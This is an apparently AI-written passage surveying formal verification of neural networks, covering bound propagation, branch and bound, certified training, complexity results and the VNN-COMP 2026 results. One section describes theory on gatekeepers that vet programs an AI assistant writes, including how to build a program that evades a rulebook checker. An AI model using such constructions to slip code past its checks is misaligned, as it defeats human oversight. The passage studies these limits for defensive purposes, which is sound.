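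So y is at most 1, and the requirement holds. Intervals gave a bound of 2 and lines gave 1.5, each in a single calculation. Finding the exact maximum took five calculations: one for the original problem, two after the first split and two after the second. The linear bound settled one case early, which saved us one of the four combinations of signs. In a large network, a verifier saves time almost entirely by settling cases early like this. In the worst case, it can't settle any early, and the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

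The choice of which neuron to split on also matters. One common strategy estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, and another tries the few most promising splits before choosing one.

Methods like CROWN have difficulty with splitting because they can't use the condition that defines a case. Suppose we want to know how small y can be when z₁ is at least 0. The first neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs at least 0, so y ≥ x₁ − x₂. The condition on z₁ means that x₁ − x₂ can't be negative. But if the program minimises x₁ − x₂ over the whole square, it gets −1, at the point (0, 1), which is outside the case.

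A linear-programming solver would take the condition into account, but slowly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does so faster by subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from the bound, where β is any non-negative number. Since x₁ − x₂ isn't negative in this case, the subtraction can't raise the bound, so it remains valid. The bound becomes (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂), and with β = 1 it is 0, the true minimum. In a real network, the program uses a separate β for each neuron it has split on and adjusts these values by gradient ascent, along with the slopes α.

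All of this is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can work on thousands of cases at once. Wang and colleagues report that the method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. The method is complete if it runs for long enough. If someone stops it early, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still valid. In the example, that bound would be 1.5 after the first split.

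The program α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its current version, which also derives extra constraints to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, the program can pass its limits for each neuron to a mixed-integer solver, which avoids using an M that is too large.

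The more precise bounds also need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. Verifying a network with this layer on one GPU used almost 27 gigabytes at its peak, even without splitting. When they added branch and bound, the slopes α took up the most memory, because the program has to store them separately for different neurons and cases.

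### Reachable sets

Other verifiers enclose all the possible outputs in a geometric shape, and differ mainly in the shapes they use.

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so z₁ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ and z₂ = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2, so we can write it as z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e, with a new unknown e for each neuron. Adding up the two neurons gives

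y = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃ + 0.25e₄,

which lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The unknown e₂ has cancelled out, just as x₂ did before. The upper limit is the same as with lines. The lower limit is worse than the 0 that intervals gave, because a zonotope has to use parallel lines above and below the ReLU.

A star set adds linear constraints on the unknowns, so it can represent any shape with flat sides. When a neuron's sum can have either sign, an exact method cuts the star in two and keeps both pieces. This is the same as splitting on the neuron, so the number of pieces can grow just as fast. The tool NNV starts with a coarse set. If that doesn't settle the question, it moves to finer sets and finally to exact star sets.

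These methods are useful when a network controls something that moves. The verifier can work out the set of positions that the possible steering commands lead to, then use that set as the network's input at the next step.

### The collision avoidance networks from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks described earlier, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. They defined ten properties. Some apply to most or all of the networks and others to only one, because each network handles a particular previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each property covers a box of distances, angles and speeds. In the table, COC stands for "clear of conflict".

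| | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for COC stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: COC never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never COC | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never COC | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
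| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 |
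| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex settled 166 of these 171 questions in a total of about ten days. For property 6, it split into cases 548,496 times, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, and never nested more than 50 splits inside one another. Property 7, which it couldn't settle, covers every distance and angle the network accepts.

Katz and colleagues did not treat every refutation as a fault in the network. They decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. If an aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can therefore get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers treated the failure of property 8 as a real error and planned to retrain the network.

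They also checked local robustness for one of the networks, around five arbitrarily chosen inputs. The proof time depended heavily on the size of the region checked. Around one of these inputs, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input value alters the advisory. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

Faster programs appeared within a year. In tests by ReluVal's developers, Reluplex took 23,213 seconds (almost six and a half hours) on property 5, and ReluVal took 217 seconds. Neurify, the program in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), replaced ReluVal's bounds with tighter linear ones and took 21 seconds. That paper also reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex give false counterexamples for two networks that were safe. Anyone can catch this kind of error by running the network on the supposed counterexample,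 but a false proof is harder to catch because there is no single input to try.

The same networks are still a standard test. In the 2026 competition, the organisers checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Each program had up to 116 seconds per question, or about six hours in total. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. These included property 7 and the four cases of property 1 that Reluplex couldn't settle.

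Some of this improvement is due to hardware, since all three programs ran on a machine with a modern GPU. But hardware can't explain most of the difference between Reluplex and Neurify, which appeared only a year apart. Ladner and colleagues checked the programs' counterexamples by running the networks on them, but the rules did not yet require proofs that another program could check. The three programs used different methods and arrived at the same totals, which is some reassurance that the proofs are right.

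### Certified training

The methods so far change only the verifier. Developers can also use certified training, which means training the network so that its properties are easier to prove.

Ordinary training reduces a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. In certified training, the program also draws a box around the example and propagates interval bounds through the network. It then calculates the loss for the worst scores that these bounds allow: the right class gets its lowest possible score, and every other class gets its highest. No input in the box can have a larger loss than this. The training program reduces a mixture of the two:

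> total loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the provable bound counts. The interval calculation uses only multiplication, addition and taking the larger of two numbers, so backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the bound, just as it does for the ordinary loss.

The example shows this effect if the second neuron has an adjustable weight w, so that y = ReLU(z₁) + w × ReLU(z₂). For w between 0 and 1, the interval bound is 1 + w. Training that penalises this bound pushes w down. Once w reaches 0.2, a single interval calculation proves that y is at most 1.2, without lines or splitting.

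Lowering w made the proof easier but did not make the network any safer in this respect, because the true maximum of y was 1 all along. It also reduced the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.2, which would be wrong if the task required an output of 1 there. Certified training therefore often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and developers choose κ to balance accuracy against ease of proof.

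Intervals give the loosest bounds, but they are practical for training because they take little computation, and the training program has to recompute the bounds every time it adjusts the weights. Training also changes the weights in ways that make the intervals tighter. Some developers instead use zonotopes, which track more closely how the neurons' values depend on one another.

In adversarial training, a related technique that doesn't use bounds, the program searches for adversarial examples and trains the network on them. This often makes the network more robust, but the search may miss a change to the input that causes a higher loss, so a low loss on the examples it finds doesn't prove that the network is robust. Some methods, such as MTL-IBP, combine adversarial training with bounds. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of the loss on an adversarial example and the worst-case loss computed from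 intervals. One set of test networks in the 2026 competition was trained this way.

A low worst-case loss covers only the boxes around the training examples. To prove that the network is robust around a new picture, someone still has to run a verifier on that picture. They can start with intervals and turn to branch and bound if those aren't enough.

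## Does computational complexity set a limit on such proofs?

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, but in the worst case they must still check twice as many cases for each added neuron. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can help show whether a cleverer method could avoid this doubling.

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². NP contains those where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question of whether any permitted input violates the requirement seems to be in NP, because a computer can check a proposed violation by running the network on it. A problem is NP-complete if it is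 in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues set out to prove that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Both proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses with three entries, and each entry is a variable or its negation. The question is whether we can make the variables true or false in such a way that every clause has at least one true entry. Sälzer and Lange's example has four variables and three clauses:

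- A or B or C
- not A or B or not C
- not B or C or D

To turn this into a network, we give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A negated entry has the value 1 − x. Each clause has a penalty of ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three entries. The penalty is 0 when at least one entry is true and 1 when none is. With A and C true and B and D false, the second clause has s = 0, so its penalty is 1. If we make C false as well, all three penalties are 0, so the formula has a solution.

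However, a network's inputs don't have to be 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, each clause has s = 1.5 and all the penalties are 0. This is true of any formula, even one with no solution, so the network also needs a penalty for inputs between 0 and 1. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) provides one. It equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. If all four inputs are 0.5, these terms add up to 2.

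The network's output is the sum of all the penalties:

> y = Σ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)) + Σ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. None of the penalties can be negative, so y is 0 only if the inputs describe a solution to the formula. To prove that y is greater than 0 for every permitted input, a verifier must show that the formula has no solution. A small network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons is enough for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

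The proof by Katz and colleagues used a different term to rule out values between 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it ruled out nothing, since even 0.5 passed. The argument that the problem is in NP also had a gap. It used the violating input as evidence without showing that its numbers could be short enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active neurons as evidence. Given this list, the network reduces to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. So if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, no matter how many inputs the network has.

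Proving that a property holds for all inputs is the opposite question, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is coNP-complete. A single input can refute a property, but a branch-and-bound proof may have to list exponentially many cases. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, then for any proof format that a computer can check in polynomial time, some true properties of networks have no proof of polynomial length, and a better search algorithm would not help.

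### Smaller and simpler networks

Restricting the network's design does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the specification only limits each input and output separately. They also prove that it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases can take only three values: zero, any one negative number and any one positive number.

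Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks with at most four neurons per layer, where each neuron may include linear steps before and after its ReLU. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the case of two is open.

The problem can remain NP-complete even if we accept a margin of error. Suppose we only want to distinguish networks with some output within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks whose outputs all stay more than 2δ away. Bournez and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer and smooth activation functions, including the widely used tanh and sigmoid.

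### Networks that run repeatedly

So far, the network has run only once for each input. A network that controls a vehicle runs again and again, and its output affects its next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version of this, in which a network with four neurons per layer takes in four numbers between 0 and 1, outputs four new ones, and receives those as its next input. They ask whether any starting point in a given region leads to a given target region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

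- If the problem statement writes out the limit T as T marks, the question is NP-complete.
- If it gives T as a binary number, the question is NEXP-complete. Thirty binary digits are enough to specify a billion steps, so a short question can be about a very long run. NEXP is like NP, but allows exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.
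- With no limit, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The proof shows that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of zeros and ones. The network stores the tape as a single number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. To move along the tape, the network multiplies this number by 4 and removes the leading digit. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and don't represent a tape. One of the four numbers therefore signals an error by rising above zero when the network reads an invalid digit and never returning to zero. This signal has the same purpose as the penalty for in-between values in the 3-SAT network.

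Undecidability comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program D could always answer it. We could then write a program P that runs D on P's own code, loops forever if D predicts that P will stop, and stops otherwise. D would be wrong about P, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has. For instance, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a password. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M silently and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when M stops, so a checker that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

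This argument doesn't apply to a network that runs once, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Many properties of a ReLU network, including local robustness, can be expressed in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Bollig uses automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits to show that this arithmetic is decidable.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process texts of varying length. At each position in the text, a mechanism called attention combines information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, consider transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it, and ask whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts. They prove that this is undecidable under the following assumptions:

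- The text can have any length.
- The transformer calculates with unlimited precision.
- Attention uses only the positions with the highest score, and a small ReLU network can help compute the scores.
- The numbers that encode each position can include a running sum of the positions so far.

The problem remains undecidable even if the bits of precision grow only logarithmically with the text's length. If the text has a maximum length, the problem is NP-complete or NEXP-complete, again depending on how the limit is written in the problem statement.

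### What changes on a real computer

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, so the tape construction does not work on them. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, enough for 26 symbols of tape. Any rounding error also grows fourfold each time the network moves along the tape.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that with fixed precision, the question about transformers becomes decidable even for texts of unlimited length. But it is still NEXP-hard if the transformer can encode positions in any way.

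Language models in use also have a maximum text length, so in principle someone could run the model on every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of length 1,000. Finite precision and bounded inputs therefore remove the undecidability, but the computation required can still be far beyond any computer.

### Programs that an AI system writes

Rice's theorem applies more directly to programs that AI systems write. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper uses a finite rulebook, and every approval needs evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that any such rulebook will either fail to approve some programs that never perform a forbidden action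 or approve some that do. The proof uses the same construction as the password example.

Violations of this rule are easier to confirm, because one can run the program until it performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle considers two other rules, that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that the program must eventually answer every request. No rulebook can confirm all violations of these two rules either.

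One of the paper's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any practical test run will find nothing wrong, but approving the program would require proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but unapproved. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

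A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finished early would be wrong about that program. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It also means that a program with m bits of memory, which can pass through up to 2ᵐ states before it repeats itself, can force an always-correct checker to take on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

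These theorems are less restrictive than they may sound, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. If it rejects every program that comes without a proof of safety, it will never approve an unsafe one. It will also reject some useful programs, and how many depends on what the assistant writes. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the troublesome cases are contrived and rarely come up by chance. Someone could submit such programs on purpose, but a gatekeeper that requires proof would reject them.

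### Worst cases and trained networks

For networks that run once, the hardness results rule out a fast general method only if P and NP differ. Most researchers expect that they do, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The question was still open on 29 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered the VP versus VNP problem a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), but solving it doesn't settle P versus NP. Even a proof that P equals NP might not make verification practical, because a polynomial-time method could still take n¹⁰⁰ steps.

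If P and NP differ, no method can be both fast and correct for every network. A method could still be fast on every network if it sometimes returns "unknown", or be both fast and correct on the networks people train. On the collision avoidance networks, for example, Reluplex had to check only a tiny fraction of the possible cases for the properties it settled.

A verifier can save so much work because it only has to split on neurons whose sums can change sign within the region it is checking. If 20 of 300 neurons have such sums, it has to solve at most 2²⁰ (about a million) linear programs. Bournez and colleagues say the number of such neurons governs complete verifiers in practice. They leave its exact effect on complexity as an open problem, and acknowledge that their worst-case results alone do not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

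Undecidable problems can also have many easy cases. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program that recognises correctly nested brackets needs only four rules. Two count the opening and closing brackets so far, one detects any point where the closing brackets are ahead, and the last accepts the text if this never happened and the totals match. Even whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all is undecidable in general, but Jiang and colleagues translated such programs into a form that an existing model checker could handle. Their tool took at most 300 seconds per test problem to find a program from examples and verify it.

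However, these were short programs in a readable language. There is no general way to translate a trained transformer into C-RASP, so the results don't show that the transformer's weights are easy to verify.

### Proofs that use what a network has learned

Most verifiers use the same procedure for every network of a given design. A person who understood how a particular network solves its task might be able to write a much shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on transformers small enough to understand in detail.

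The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 percent of sequences. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. Although such a bound concerns an average, it is a proof claim because it covers every input rather than a sample that could be misleading.

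The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in it. The simplest proof runs the transformer on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. They chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could run the transformer on every sequence.

To find shorter proofs, they studied the transformers' weights and worked out how the transformers solve the task. Each transformer gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the numbers it attends to. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 therefore gets about 53 percent of the attention, although there are three 40s.

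They turned this understanding into 101 other proof strategies. One uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so if the transformer is right for certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right for the original. The proof then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The other 100 avoid checking all these combinations by simplifying parts of the transformer and assuming the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 transformers.

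| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all those combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the part that bypasses attention | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications, with a cruder limit on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

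The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the limit it proves is less than five percentage points lower. For this task, understanding the network avoids almost all the computation needed to check every input. The figures further down are much lower because the proofs simplify parts of the transformer, not because the transformers are less accurate.

Gross and colleagues also found that for proofs of the same length, the limit was tighter when the simplified version was closer to what the transformer computed. This supports the idea that understanding the transformer makes the short proofs work.

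The main obstacle was the small, irregular errors that remain after each simplification. In the real transformer these mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which none of them cancel, unless it can rule that out. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but to 10 if they all have the same sign. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the limit they could prove on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

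Gross and colleagues used transformers without ordinary ReLU layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the approach to a ReLU layer that researchers had treated as a black box. It explains the layer and gives a formal proof for it, in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

People still had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build them automatically. The method uses a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe the values in all of a network's layers using one shared set of features. In a test on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method produced informative limits within single layers, but not for the whole model.

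One reason is that errors from one layer pass into the next, where they can grow. If each layer can at most double an error, the proof has to allow for an error about a thousand times larger after ten layers, even if the real error stays small. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. That might give more useful figures for larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof.

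## How far do verifiers lag behind the networks in use?

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its results are the best public record of what verifiers can do, but they need careful interpretation. The competition's networks are far smaller than the most capable ones in use, and developers of competing verifiers propose many of the questions.

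### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, 11 teams entered 13 verifiers, all run on rented machines of equal cost. Each question gave a network, a property and a time limit. Teams earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. They could leave a question open without penalty, so guessing raised a team's expected score only if it was at least 94 percent sure.

The main part of the competition, the regular track, had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. They covered 467 networks, ranging in size from about a hundred weights to 138 million. The verifier α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote, was close behind with 3,108. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the sets.

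| Task of the network | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photos with small transformers, 10 classes | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
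| Classifying photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying photos, 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and left more than a third of the transformer properties unresolved. The choice of properties and time limits explains part of the difference. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes. The transformer set excludes every image that a simple method could easily verify, and it allows only 100 seconds per property. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

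Verifiers show little sign of lagging behind small networks that control or monitor machinery. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 weights, that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Seven of the verifiers settled all 62 questions about them. Another set of questions concerns networks meant to certify the safety of a control system. The properties have to hold for every state the system can be in, not only near some examples. These networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, proving six properties and refuting six.

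The competition grew considerably in a year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted verifiers in 2025 and one withdrew, and that the regular track had 16 sets. The share of questions solved is hard to compare across years because the questions change, but the size of the largest network is easier to track. VGG16, a 2014 design, has been available to the competition since 2022.

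### Why 94 percent overstates what verifiers can do

The companies behind the most capable closed models do not publish how many weights those models have. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Proposing such a model for the competition would have little point, since no verifier could check any property of it.

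The teams also help choose the questions. Developers of competing verifiers proposed at least 13 of the 24 sets in the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven. A set enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. This is reasonable for a competition, because it produces questions that some verifiers can answer and others can't, but it also makes the share solved depend on what the participants consider worth trying.

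Many of the questions were easy. Konstantin Kaulen wrote one entry, SuperSimple, as a deliberately basic verifier to serve as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the question. It never splits a problem into cases, yet it settled 1,551 questions, or 46 percent. Some designers removed easy questions to make their sets harder, as with the transformers, so the overall share could easily have been higher or lower.

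The sentence classifiers alone account for 1,080 questions, almost a third of the total. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share would be 91 percent.

Most of the questions about images concern very small changes. For the transformers, each colour value of each pixel may change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another set concerns a robot's camera that is pointed at an object indoors and may move by on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of these 100 questions, but a real robot's camera moves much further between two pictures.

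Designers often simplify the networks too. The two transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify. The transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test photos correctly, although there are just ten classes. For a set on object detection, the designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known network, with a much smaller one.

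A verifier can also settle a question by showing that the network violates the property. More than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers were refutations. For the traffic sign networks, it found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none.

### What certified training costs

Certified training makes proofs easier, but the resulting networks are less accurate. One of the competition's sets, proposed by Kaulen, shows how much accuracy is lost. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

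In the table, standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A permitted change of 8/255 means that each colour value may go up or down by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

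| Images | Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
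| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good networks with ordinary training classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, a developer who wants proofs therefore gives up almost 40 percentage points of accuracy and still gets a proof for only about one image in three.

A faster verifier would hardly help in this case. At 8/255, the normal network classifies 21.7 percent of the images correctly but without a proof. The verifier timed out on only 1.34 percent of all images. On the rest of the unproven ones, it finished without a proof, which for a complete verifier means that it found an adversarial example. Even a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy to at most 36.83 percent, so developers would need more robust networks to go higher.

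At 2/255, the verifier is more of an obstacle. The wide network has the higher standard accuracy and the lower certified accuracy, but verification timed out on 14.33 percent of its images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent, compared with 66.04 to 72.62 percent for the normal network, so we can't tell which is more robust. A developer who chose by certified accuracy might just be choosing the network that is easier to verify.

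Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those checks used almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. The networks have seven layers, which is small by current standards.

### Transformers

In an ordinary network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input to calculate its attention scores. A verifier that works with linear bounds has to replace each of these products with linear functions that bound it.

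Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1, and we want an upper limit on qk + q − k. In this range, qk is never more than q − k + 1. Substituting this for qk gives 2q − 2k + 1, which can be as large as 5. But qk is also never more than k − q + 1, and substituting this instead gives 1, which is the true maximum. For qk − q + k, the first substitution is better.

An earlier method for transformers always used the first substitution. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the two. Any such average of two valid limits is also valid, so the program can adjust the weighting for each product by gradient-based optimisation, as α-CROWN does with its slopes.

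They tested this on ten transformers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The largest of the standard ones have six layers, and their layer sizes imply about 9 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. In each of the 1,400 tasks, the verifier looked for the largest change to a single word that provably leaves the judgement the same. For the six-layer transformers, that change was up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier method. However, on one collection of reviews, the average time per task rose from 11 to 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) on two GPUs.

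A "change to a word" here means a change to the list of numbers that represents it. The proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers are close enough to those of the original word. It does not cover sentences in which several words change at once.

After calculating the scores, a transformer applies softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. The transformer then uses these values as weights in an average. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the exact minimum of this average when each score can vary independently within known limits.

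Take three positions with the values 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that each score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average is smallest when the low values have high scores and the high values have low scores, so we only need to decide where to draw the line:

- If no position has a high score, the average is 2.
- If only the first has a high score, it is 1.64.
- If the first two have high scores, it is 1.73.
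- If all three have high scores, it is 2 again.

The minimum is therefore 1.64. For 49 positions, there are 50 places to draw the line, but 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) ways to set every score to either its highest or lowest value.

This made a large difference for some very small networks. One distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones by dividing each image into 16 patches. With pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could prove robust rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. For a complete transformer block that classifies pictures of clothing, certified accuracy with pixel changes of up to 0.02 rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent, while standard accuracy was 70.8 percent.

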